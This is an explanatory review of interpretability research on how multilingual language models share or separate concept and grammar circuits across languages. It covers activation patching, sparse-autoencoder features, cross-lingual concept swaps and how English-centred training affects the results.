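# Shared and language-specific concept circuits in multilingual language models, and what English-centred fine-tuning does to them

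## Concepts, circuits and fine-tuning in a multilingual model

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that continues text in many languages, using the same weights for all of them. The English word "small" and the French word "petit" enter it as unrelated symbols. The network might process their shared meaning with the same internal parts in both languages, or with separate parts that produce matching answers. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "concept" for a mental representation that different languages express in different words. A grammatical property such as "plural subject" can also count as a concept, since French and English both have it and mark it with different forms.

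Where a network processes a concept, which language it answers in and the quality of its answer are separate matters. A model may work out the right meaning but reply in English to a French question, which researchers call language confusion. It may also reply in perfect French but get the fact wrong.

### One prompt through the network

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. In the prompt *The opposite of "small" is "*, the word "small" is common and usually gets its own token. In the French version, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*, the word "contraire" may be split into several. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

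From here on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) mainly experiments on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers and a stream 2,560 numbers wide. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head at the final quotation mark can copy information from the stream at "small" to its own position, where the model predicts the answer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within each position. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a number from the stream and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, back to the stream.

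After the last layer the model turns the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token on its list, and then converts the scores into probabilities. "Large" should come out near the top after the English prompt and "grand" after the French one. Because the stream is a sum, the score for a token $t$ is also a sum, apart from a normalisation step:

$$\text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_c f^c(x)\cdot u_t$$

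Here $f^c(x)$ is the vector that component $c$ adds at the last position, and $u_t$ is the fixed output vector for $t$. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, use this to calculate how much each head or neuron directly contributes to an answer. The calculation misses indirect contributions, so a head that retrieves "small" for a later neuron may contribute almost nothing directly to "large" and still be necessary for producing it.

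### Features

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because most of them fire for several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \hat h = b + \sum_f a_f\, d_f, \qquad a_f \ge 0 \text{ and mostly } 0$$

Each dictionary vector $d_f$ is a feature, and $a_f$ measures how active the feature is. In the autoencoders that Qian and Scherrer describe, hundreds of features are active at once, out of tens or hundreds of thousands. People name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. No experiment on features can test the leftover $h - \hat h$, so a poor reconstruction limits what such experiments can establish.

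In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the "opposite of small" prompt to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of several layers, so researchers can trace paths between features. They found features for smallness, features for the operation "antonym", and features that track which language the quotation marks belong to. The meaning features lead to the concept of "large", and the language features select the word for it. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit diagram for all three. They also say that the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published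 cases are successes.

### Activation patching

The gap between 20 and 10 is a reminder that an active component need not matter much. To find out what matters, researchers intervene. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs of the model: a clean run whose activations the researcher saves, a corrupted run on an altered prompt, and a patched run, which repeats the altered prompt with one saved activation in place of its own. An invented example, with "hot" in place of "small" as the alteration:

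| Run | Score for "large" | Score for "cold" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: opposite of "small" | 9.0 | 5.0 | +4.0 |
| Corrupted: opposite of "hot" | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Patched: opposite of "hot", one head's output from the clean run | 7.0 | 4.5 | +2.5 |

The fraction recovered compares the gain from the patch with the whole distance between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5-(-2.0)}{4.0-(-2.0)} = 0.75$$

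Zero means the patch had no effect, and one means it fully restored the clean answer. A negative value indicates a component that works against the right answer, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà found such a head in Gemma 2B.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the difference can rise either because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost. In the example above, a patch that only damaged the network and lowered "cold" from 6.0 to 4.0 would score 0.33 without supplying any information about "large". They also distinguish copying clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, from copying corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. If two heads can each produce the behaviour, corrupting one may change little, so the necessity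 test can understate the importance of both.

The choice of altered prompt matters just as much, because patching only locates what differs between the two prompts. Swapping "small" for "hot" locates the adjective but not the antonym operation, which is present in both. Researchers could locate that operation by changing "opposite" to "synonym", and the language signal by asking the same question in French. In this literature, a circuit is the set of components that researchers identify through such tests as responsible for a behaviour, together with their connections. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers seldom claim to have found the smallest such set.

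### Pretraining, fine-tuning and three ways for English to dominate

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a vast body of text, and the developer's training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. This produces the base model, which continues text and so may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good answers. In preference tuning, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely. Instruction tuning and preference tuning are both forms of fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, selected dataset.

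English can already dominate during pretraining. Körner and colleagues study EuroLLM, whose developers set out to cover European languages, but English still made up 50% of the data for the first nine-tenths of pretraining and 32.5% for the rest. French and Spanish had around 6% each, Estonian and Finnish around 1%. A finished chat model's tendency to favour English is therefore not, by itself, evidence that fine-tuning caused it.

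*English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) describes the training that follows pretraining as still predominantly English-centred. This is partly because good answers and careful comparisons cost money to write, and the existing collections are mostly in English. To study how models call software tools in eleven languages, the team had to use a language model to translate an English dataset. English tuning also carries over to other languages to some degree, which makes it tempting to tune only in English.

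English can also dominate the tools used to study a model. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), most sparse autoencoders are trained on English-only text. Such an autoencoder may have no feature for a French signal, which then ends up in the reconstruction error. The study trained English-only and multilingual autoencoders with the same architecture and the same amount of text, 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia, and used their features to steer a model toward a chosen output language. The multilingual version did better on every reported measure in Gemma 2 9B, while the gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller. The autoencoder's training data therefore changes the result even when the model under study stays the same.

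It is less clear how the mix of languages in an autoencoder's training text affects the number of features specific to each language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used autoencoders trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. These five languages had fewer features of their own than the other languages did, the opposite of what we would expect if more training text in a language produced more features for it. The study's suggestion to balance training text evenly across languages is sensible, but the finding is a correlation across languages that differ in many other ways.

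### What "shared" can mean

A claim that two languages share a circuit can mean four things. The same components may matter in both (shared location). Those components may write the same information in the same form (shared signal). An activation from a run in one language may have its usual effect when inserted into a run in the other (shared effect). Or training in one language may change behaviour in the other (shared learning).

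Several kinds of sharing sometimes occur together. In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found one attention head that matters for verb agreement in both English and Spanish. It writes singular or plural along a single direction in both languages, and the direction found in English can be used to flip the number of a Spanish verb. English and Spanish share location, signal and effect in this case, but the "opposite of small" prompt can show that the three do not always coincide.

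A head that recovers about three-quarters of the answer in English and about as much in French might still write unrelated vectors in the two languages, each with its own set of later neurons to act on it. The languages would then share the location of the signal but not the signal itself. Comparisons between tasks support this concern. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that different tasks overlap much more in their heads and MLPs than in the connections between them. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) measured how much of the model's behaviour on one task a circuit from another task reproduces. For naming a country from its capital and naming the category of a thing, the overlap in components was 0.58, but the category circuit reproduced 0.61 of the capital behaviour and the capital circuit only 0.2 of the category behaviour, so no single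 overlap figure could predict both results. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) separates structural overlap (connections in both circuits, divided by connections in either) from functional overlap, because a circuit may support another task even when the two circuits have few connections in common. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares languages by correlating the sizes of head-by-head patching effects, a measure of location, and then separately checks what the heads attend to.

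The head might also write the same "large size" direction in both languages, where an observer can easily detect it, while the later French neurons depend on some other part of the head's output. Adding the English direction would then have no effect on "grand", even though both languages share that direction. Qian and Scherrer report a mismatch of this kind for output language. Sparse features clearly show a late distinction between related target languages, but interventions at the final prompt token don't change the language the model chooses.

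Finally, suppose the swap succeeds, and the model is then fine-tuned on English text until it gives "tiny" as the opposite of "small". Training could achieve this by changing weights that only English output uses, which would leave the French answer as "grand". Languages can therefore share the swap's effect without sharing what the model learns in fine-tuning. The closest evidence concerns facts. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in pretraining text and estimated how much one exposure in a foreign language is worth relative to one in the language of the test. The estimate was 0.9% for a 360-million-parameter English–Arabic model and still only 5.9% at 7 billion parameters. They then trained a model on two copies of English whose tokens had different identity numbers. The two sets of token vectors had similar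 structures, but matching words did not line up, and essentially no knowledge transferred between the copies.

Other set-ups give less discouraging results. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed Persian mentions of certain entities from the training data and reported a transfer score of 39.9% for facts available only in English, though this score is on a different scale from Gaber and colleagues' measure. Neither study ran concept swaps on the same facts, so the gap between shared effect and shared learning is plausible but not demonstrated. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that fine-tuning in almost any language improved accuracy in all the languages they tested. They measured only behaviour, so their result doesn't show where in the model the improvement arose, and several internal arrangements could explain it.

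### The three-stage account

The usual hypothesis about how shared and language-specific circuits work together, which Körner and colleagues trace through several earlier papers, has three stages. Early layers map the input language into a common space of concepts, middle layers process those concepts, and late layers map the result into the output language. On this account, "small" and "petit" converge on a shared concept, the same computation finds the antonym of both, and only then does the network select "large" or "grand".

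There is decent evidence that multilingual models share features across languages mainly in their middle layers. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features that activate on paragraphs and on their translations, and found that the overlap was highest in the middle of the network and low at both ends. But the middle layers may be biased towards English. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" often have a stronger effect on the English word than on its equivalents in other languages. The logit lens, which passes a middle layer's activation through the model's final word-prediction step, also often yields English words for prompts in other languages.

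Qian and Scherrer's results complicate the order of events in the three-stage account. They copied the state at the last prompt token from translations that Gemma 3 4B did well into ones it did badly. At layers 15 and 16, the patch switched the output to English, and a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well as one from the matching sentence. Content made a difference only from layer 17, and the choice of a particular non-English language came at layer 24. In a reading-comprehension test, content also began to matter at layer 17, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.71 with the matching state and stayed near chance with an unrelated one. However, these results cover only the last prompt token. The sentence's meaning may have been present at its own words in earlier layers, before an attention head moved it, so the result refines the three-stage account more than it refutes it.

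Facts are a harder case for the hypothesis. In a controlled setting, *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) traced failures of cross-lingual recall to separate representations of the same fact in each language, which emerged very early in training. A shared space might include everyday words like "small" but exclude much of what a model learned in only one language. For everyday words, at least, patching can test the hypothesis. If it is correct, copying a concept from an English run into the middle layers of a French run should change the word but keep the output in French.

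## Replacing one concept with another across languages

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test on single-word translation. Each prompt contains five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. An English-to-French prompt might end with *English: "cloud" - Français: "*, which the model should continue with "nuage". Translation suits this test because the concept, the input language and the output language can each vary while the other two stay fixed.

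A concept's score is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to the first tokens of that concept's words in the output language. The words come from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. The main experiments use the base version of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta whose pretraining text was mostly English.

### The output language comes before the concept

The first experiment uses two runs. For example, the model translates "book" from German to Italian in the source run and "lemon" from French to Chinese in the target run. The team copies the whole residual stream at the last token of the source prompt, after a given layer, to the same layer at the last token of the target prompt, then completes the target run. They repeat this for every layer and average the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

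When the copying is done at layers 0 to 11, the model still answers with the Chinese word for "lemon". From layer 12 it answers "limone", Italian for "lemon", and from about layer 16 it answers "libro", Italian for "book". At layer 12, then, the last position of the source run already specifies Italian but doesn't yet contain "book", so the later layers of the target run still retrieve "lemon" from the target prompt.

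This order may depend on the task and the model. Qian and Scherrer's results in Gemma 3 4B only partly match it, because the choice of a particular non-English language came after the content. Dumas and colleagues also mention parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order.

"Book" in Chinese never appears in this experiment, although the three-stage account requires it. The last position contains "Italian" several layers before it contains "book", so copying it once "book" is present transfers both.

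### Changing the concept and keeping the language

To keep the target's language, the team moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated. They overwrote that position at a chosen layer and every later layer, because the last position of the prompt receives the concept over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. The model then gave the Chinese word for "book" with high probability, provided the patching started no later than layer 15. If it started later, the last position was no longer receiving information from the word.

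This looks like a shared concept, but it has a second explanation. The copied activation might contain a specifically German "book", which the model then passes to some mechanism for translating German into Chinese. Both explanations predict the same answer. To tell them apart, the team averaged activations for one concept over several languages. Suppose the activation for a concept is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell}$. Then averaging over $k$ languages gives

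$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If languages share a representation of "book", averaging its vectors across languages leaves the concept part intact and mixes only the language-specific parts. If each language instead had its own unrelated vector for "book", a German-to-Chinese mechanism shouldn't be able to use the average, and the probability of the right word should drop.

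The probability went up, and the averaged patch worked better than a patch from a single prompt. The source prompts had inputs in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian and outputs in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Averaging over prompts with the same language pair but different example words gave no such gain. The team found the same improvement in several other models, including the base models Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, and Aya 23 8B, whose developers released only an instruction-tuned version.

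One of the five source prompts had a Chinese input word and the target answers were also in Chinese, so some of the gain might come from that prompt. The averaging result is evidence against unrelated vectors for each language, but averaging would also work if the vectors were merely similar across languages, even if concept and language did not occupy cleanly separate parts of the activation. Dumas and colleagues leave open whether concept and language are entangled in subtler ways.

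A further experiment tests whether the averaged activation also works outside translation. The prompts pair words with short definitions, such as "apple" with a phrase about a fruit and its skin, and the team inserts the averaged activation for a different concept at the last word. The model then writes a definition of the inserted concept in the language of the prompt. Measured by embedding similarity, Llama 2 7B's definitions were about as close to BabelNet's as the ones it wrote when asked directly, or closer. Activations from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well, so the activation at the word seems to depend little on whether the model is about to translate the word or define it.

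All of these concepts are simple. The definition test, for example, used a list of 200 things that can be drawn. The paper did not test words with no equivalent in other languages, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

### A French mill from Spanish and Polish

Körner and colleagues applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B using 26 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during pretraining, so every model in their main experiment is a base model. In their illustration, the target prompt is to translate the Estonian "seelik" ("skirt") into French. The patch is the average of two activations for "mill", one from a Spanish-to-English prompt and one from a Polish-to-Russian prompt. After the patch, the model outputs "moulin", French for "mill".

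Neither source prompt contains any French, and the Estonian prompt never mentions a mill, so the patch must supply the concept and the target run must supply the output language. The swap can work only if the model represents "mill" similarly enough in Spanish and Polish for the average to still represent the concept, and if the layers that produce French can use that representation even though it came from other languages. A successful swap is therefore evidence of what the previous section called a shared signal with a shared effect. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because either condition could have failed.

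The measured results cover English, Russian and Chinese as output languages, and the French mill example only illustrates the method. The concepts come from Multi-SimLex, a word collection with human translations. The team chose 256 noun pairs covering 398 distinct concepts, and required that the two concepts in a pair share no word in any of the 11 languages. They also checked the whole word the model wrote, because a first-token score could count "organizer" as correct when the answer is "organ".

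They excluded English and both languages of the target prompt from the averaged sources, which removes the problem with the Chinese prompt in the earlier work. Two other kinds of patch served as comparisons:

| Where the patch comes from | Example, for a French-to-English target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over many language pairs (42 in this example) | Finnish to Polish, Polish to Spanish | As good as ordinary translation or better, for most target pairs |
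| English copying | "curtain" in English, repeated in English | Best at first for English output; no better, and sometimes worse, than the average for Chinese and Russian output |
| The target's own language pair | French to English | As good as ordinary translation or worse |

The copying control is demanding because English dominates EuroLLM's data and the model learned to copy words by its second checkpoint. If the model had first built English concepts and only later merged other languages into them, patches from English copying should have done far better than the others early in training. They did better for English output, but patches averaged over other languages were not far behind. The comparison with the target's own language pair shows that patching itself reduces performance, probably because the patch does not fully erase the original word, but the averaged patches still did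 well.

Successful swaps appeared early in pretraining and became more accurate afterwards. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on 1,811 languages, they already worked at the first public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, and improved little from there. Swaps also worked in OLMo-2 7B, which was trained on an English corpus that probably contained other languages only by accident. There, patches from English copying were generally stronger than the multilingual average, though the average improved as training went on. A model apparently needs very little text in other languages to develop some shared concepts, but more text makes them easier to use.

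The patch helped most when the output language was English, then Chinese, then Russian. The input language mattered much less than in ordinary translation, as we would expect if the patch replaces most of the model's processing of the input word. But accuracy fluctuated more when the target prompt's input was Swahili, which is absent from EuroLLM's training data.

### The two phases of EuroLLM's pretraining

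During the first 3.6 trillion tokens of EuroLLM's pretraining, most of the parallel text (sentences with their translations) paired another language with English. For the final 0.4 trillion, the developers used text aligned across many languages at once, so a Finnish sentence could be paired directly with its Polish translation. The amount of parallel text stayed about the same.

In this second phase, ordinary word translation improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Under patching, the model more often produced the exact word listed in the dataset, while the share of synonyms stayed level. Körner and colleagues credit the multi-way parallel text, which is a reasonable guess. But web text also fell from 77% of the data to 46.6%, high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books rose from 9% to 34.4%, and English's share fell. Nobody trained a version of EuroLLM in which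 only the parallel text changed, so we can't tell which of these changes caused the improvement.

### Where patching fails or changes something else

Native speakers who read the outputs for Körner and colleagues found that some of the gains from patching had other causes than a better representation. A patched translation that beats the ordinary one therefore does not necessarily show that the shared representation is better than the one the model normally uses.

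The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without a patch, but the patch changed the translation to "attorney", the correct answer in the dataset. Words for "lawyer" in the other source languages don't also mean "avocado", so averaging across the languages removes the ambiguity. The patch similarly changed the translation of the Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". The model could already translate both senses, and the patch only changed which one it produced.

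Other gains occur because the patch stops the model from copying. EuroLLM tends to repeat an input word that also exists in English. Given the French "tour", it wrote "tour" before the patch and "tower" after it. This also raised accuracy, but it is hard to count as a better representation of the concept.

This makes the gain that Dumas and colleagues found from averaging across languages harder to interpret. They described averaging as a kind of majority vote among languages, but such a vote would also settle which sense of an ambiguous word to translate. Their larger lists of accepted words reduce the problem of synonyms but not of wrong senses, so the gain is weak evidence about the quality of shared concepts. The averaged patch still works, which is enough to support the argument that shared concepts exist.

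For French and Spanish inputs with English output, the model mistranslated the least frequent concepts more often with patching than without it. This is probably because the model already translates these languages well, while its representations of rare concepts align poorly across the languages being averaged. Patching also stopped working reliably after about layer 14.

Many of the errors were near misses, such as "dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor", and "arrow" for "archer". In every language setting, partly right answers were more common than completely wrong ones, and overly general terms were more common than overly specific ones. An averaged activation can apparently capture the rough meaning even when it doesn't determine the exact word. The annotators agreed with each other reasonably well on a sample of English outputs (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement),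 though for Russian they labelled only 111 of the 256 concepts.

### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

Copying the whole residual stream at a position transfers everything represented there, including information the researchers haven't identified. Learned features allow a narrower swap. Lindsey and colleagues used them on the "opposite of small" prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is a finished, fine-tuned product, unlike Llama 2 or EuroLLM's checkpoints. They treated the task as a combination of an operation (antonym), an operand ("small") and a language, and replaced each separately.

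To change the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers used only an English prompt to find the middle-layer features that are active when the model is about to give a synonym. They then suppressed the antonym features at the last token of the English, French and Chinese prompts and put the synonym features in their place. The model gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time. The features for "large" became weaker, while features earlier in the network did not change, as expected if the operation acts after those earlier features and before the features for "large".

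To change the operand, they replaced features for small size with features for heat at the word "small", "petit" or "小". The replacement features again came from an English prompt, and the model again answered in the language of the question, but it gave the opposite of "hot". To change the language, they replaced the early language features at the last token with those of another language, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

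The synonym swap needed six times the normal activation of the synonym features, though it began to work at about four times, at a similar point in all three languages. This consistency supports a common mechanism, but the strength required suggests that the chosen features are only part of it. Lindsey and colleagues draw the same conclusion about another circuit in the same model, where interventions also had to be very strong. The diagram also omits an important step, because the antonym features seem to act on "large" partly by changing attention patterns, which their method cannot trace.

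English also works differently in this circuit. Features for an opening quotation mark in French or Chinese directly promote the word in that language. The English features mostly work by double inhibition, suppressing other features that would have suppressed the English word. The model therefore seems to answer in English by default, but this doesn't show how closely its middle layers resemble English.

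The team also ran its comparison of translated paragraphs on a smaller model. It divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either, and used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than the smaller model, particularly between Chinese and English or French. In its summary, Anthropic reports more than twice as much sharing in Haiku and attributes this to scale. But with only two models, it is hard to exclude other differences, including how well each model's set of features fits its activations.

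### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for model features that represent grammatical concepts, such as number, gender and tense, across languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, a base model whose pretraining data was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, an instruction-tuned model also used in the concept-patching work. The experiment covers all 23 languages that Aya was designed for.

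The team first trained a simple classifier to detect each grammatical property in each language from the activations at layer 16, the middle of the network. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer. For each classifier, they then estimated which of the autoencoder's features most influenced its output and kept the top 32. These sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages, measured as shared features divided by all features in either set. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

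Switching off every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the average performance of the Llama 3 classifiers to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Switching off only the most multilingual quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small group of features seems to account for most of the drop.

These numbers describe what the classifiers use, which may differ from what the model's later layers use. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed, for example, that some features with a large effect on the classifier had no comparable effect on the text the model wrote.

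Their translation experiment tests the model's own behaviour more directly. While Llama 3 translated short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, they set one multilingual feature to a multiple of its usual maximum, testing 64 examples in each setting. This often changed present tense to past, or masculine to feminine, although for some properties a single feature was too weak. Other grammatical properties usually stayed the same, which fits the fairly low average overlap of 13.9% between the feature sets for different properties. Some pairs overlap more, such as masculine and singular at 40.6%, which makes sense because languages often express both in one word, like the French "il".

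The evidence has the usual problems of steering experiments, since the team had to tune the steering strength for each property and language, and some interventions produced nonsense. The team also used their classifiers to judge whether a translation had changed, so this test is less independent of the first than it looks.

Overlap was similar in the two models, and Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that shared grammar may not require balanced pretraining data. However, they trained the autoencoders on The Pile, which is mostly English. They checked that the autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but training on mostly English text could still make the sharing look greater than it is. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, since Llama 3 and Aya differ in their pretraining as well.

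### From single words to whole sentences

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, ask whether models translate full sentences through the same kind of shared space. If they do, a model that can read Turkish and write Hindi should need no special mechanism for the pair. The first part of the paper tests this without looking inside the model. It predicts translation quality from how well the model handles each language alone:

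$$t_{ST} = \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T + \beta_0$$

Here $t_{ST}$ is the quality of translation from language $S$ to language $T$, measured by BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation. $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's scores on a single-language test in each language, and the $\beta$s are fitted constants. Across 18 languages, with test scores from GlobalMMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the formula explained 73.9% of the variation in translation quality for Llama-3.1-8B and 51.0% for the instruction-tuned Aya-23-8B. Adding the product $l_S \cdot l_T$ raised the figure for Llama to 74.1% and left the figure for Aya unchanged.

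The product is a poor proxy for a language-pair mechanism, though, because it would detect that two strong languages do unusually well together, but not that Spanish and Portuguese do because they are closely related. A better test in the same paper gives each language one score as a source and one as a target. Together, these scores explain 93.2% of the variation in translation scores in Llama and 87.9% in Aya. The remainder includes any effects specific to particular language pairs, along with noise.

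The team then used 56 translation directions between eight languages to estimate how much each attention head favours the right translation of a sentence over the translation of a different sentence. Several heads in Llama were among the top 20 in all 56 directions. Switching off the ten most helpful heads for a target language lowered translation quality by roughly twice as much as switching off random heads from the same layers. It also lowered performance on GlobalMMLU more, but did about the same damage on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. This suggests that the model uses the same heads to translate between many language pairs, but it is less clear that it also relies on those heads for everything it does within one language.

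In the paper's last experiment, on shared learning, Brinton and colleagues fine-tuned the base models of Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B to improve their Xhosa. They trained two versions of each on 100 million tokens per version, one on paired Xhosa and English sentences and the other on ordinary unpaired text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German.

| Translation | Before | Unpaired text | Paired text |
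|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Xhosa to English | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 |
| TinyAya, Xhosa to English | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 |
| Llama, English to Xhosa | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 |
| TinyAya, English to Xhosa | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 |

For translation into English, unpaired text gave 99% of the gain from paired text in Llama and 73% in TinyAya. We would expect this if the model only needed to learn to map Xhosa into a representation space from which it could already write English. For translation into Xhosa, Llama got only about 38% of the gain from unpaired text, while TinyAya did slightly better with unpaired text than with paired text. However, all the scores into Xhosa are so low that neither result is strong evidence. According to the paper, models probably have some mechanisms specific to translation alongside the shared ones.

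Unlike single nouns, sentences raise the problem of word order. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) studies this in two base models, Llama 3 8B and mGPT 1.3B, and one fine-tuned model, Aya Expanse 8B. In one example, the target run translates "I saw the green car" into French, where the noun comes first and the next word should be "voiture". The source run translates "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the adjective comes first and the next word should be "rode". The researchers copy activations from the source run into the target run at the end of the prompt, one layer at a time, much as in the book and lemon experiment.

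In Llama 3, copying the activation at early layers changes nothing. From layer 14, the most probable word is "verte", French for "green". It is still in French and about the car, but it is the adjective, which Dutch would put first. The most probable word becomes the Dutch "groene" ("green") from layer 17 and "rode" ("red") from layer 19. If we take the adjective as a sign of Dutch word order, the model determines the order first, then the language, then the concept. But the example can't show that the model has planned the order of the phrase, because the copied activation might only encode that an adjective comes next.

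The paper reports the same sequence in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The datasets cover adjectives, the order of subject, verb and object, and modal verbs. Changing order alone had a small effect, adding at most 0.10 to the probability of the relevant word at its best layer, averaged over languages, compared with up to 0.65 once language and concept had changed too. In two of the three mGPT results the effect of order rounds to zero, so those two only weakly support any sequence.

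In Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, much of the effect seems to go through a single attention head. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average from a language with a different word order, the model's preference between noun and adjective shifted slightly, but it did not become more likely to answer in that language. Using an average from a language with the same word order had little effect. This did not hold when the model was translating into German, and the researchers did not establish why. The directions of the head's average outputs also did not group by word order. Languages may therefore share the head and some of its effect without an obvious common signal.

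Nearly all of these sentences are short and artificial. In a test on 27 natural sentences, mGPT and Aya Expanse showed signs of the same sequence and Llama 3 did not, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

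## One task's circuit compared in two or more languages

Swapping a concept shows that a model can use the same activation in two languages, but it doesn't identify all the heads and neurons involved. To find those, researchers can trace the circuit for one small task in one language and then again in another. In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for English and Chinese with two tasks. The first has the same structure in both languages, while the second requires a change of verb form only in English.

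### Who gets the drink?

The first task is indirect-object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied it in GPT-2 small, an English model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model can solve this by finding all the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and giving the other. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of prompts.

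Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's answer. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before. The same information also arrives by a second route, in which previous-token heads copy "John" to the word after it and induction heads at the second "John" attend to that copy. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to reduce later heads' attention to both occurrences of "John". These later heads, called name movers, then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

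The circuit also has negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and backup name movers, which copy "Mary" only when researchers disable the regular ones.

Wang and colleagues traced the connections with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only along a chosen route. For example, they could give the name movers an S-inhibition head's output from a prompt with three unrelated names, while leaving the direct route from that head to the answer unchanged. This separates heads that act directly on the answer from heads that act through other heads.

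A Chinese version of the sentence might read 玛丽和约翰去了商店，约翰把饮料给了, which should continue with 玛丽 ("Mary"). The drink comes before the verb, but the names follow the same pattern, so the same steps would work.

### The same heads in BLOOM

Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate fifteen sentence templates and the names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. They gave both versions to BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, which preferred the right name in 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones.

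For 50 prompts in each language, the team estimated how much each head contributed to the residual stream and counted how often the contribution passed a threshold. Across heads, these frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese. As a control, the team compared the English prompts with an unrelated English task, the past-tense task described below, and found a correlation of 0.48.

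The control matters because some heads are active in almost any task. Many of the heads shared by the two English tasks also appeared in the Chinese results, and these probably have little to do with indirect objects. The gap between 0.48 and 0.72 is better evidence of a shared circuit than 0.72 alone, but with only one control task it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from similarities such as names appearing in both sets of prompts.

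Path patching gives firmer evidence. It identified nearly the same heads in both languages, and these heads passed the tests Wang and colleagues designed for each role, such as whether a name mover copies the name it attends to. In BLOOM, English and Chinese therefore share the location of this circuit and the role of each head. This comparison would not detect whether a name mover receives different signals in the two languages.

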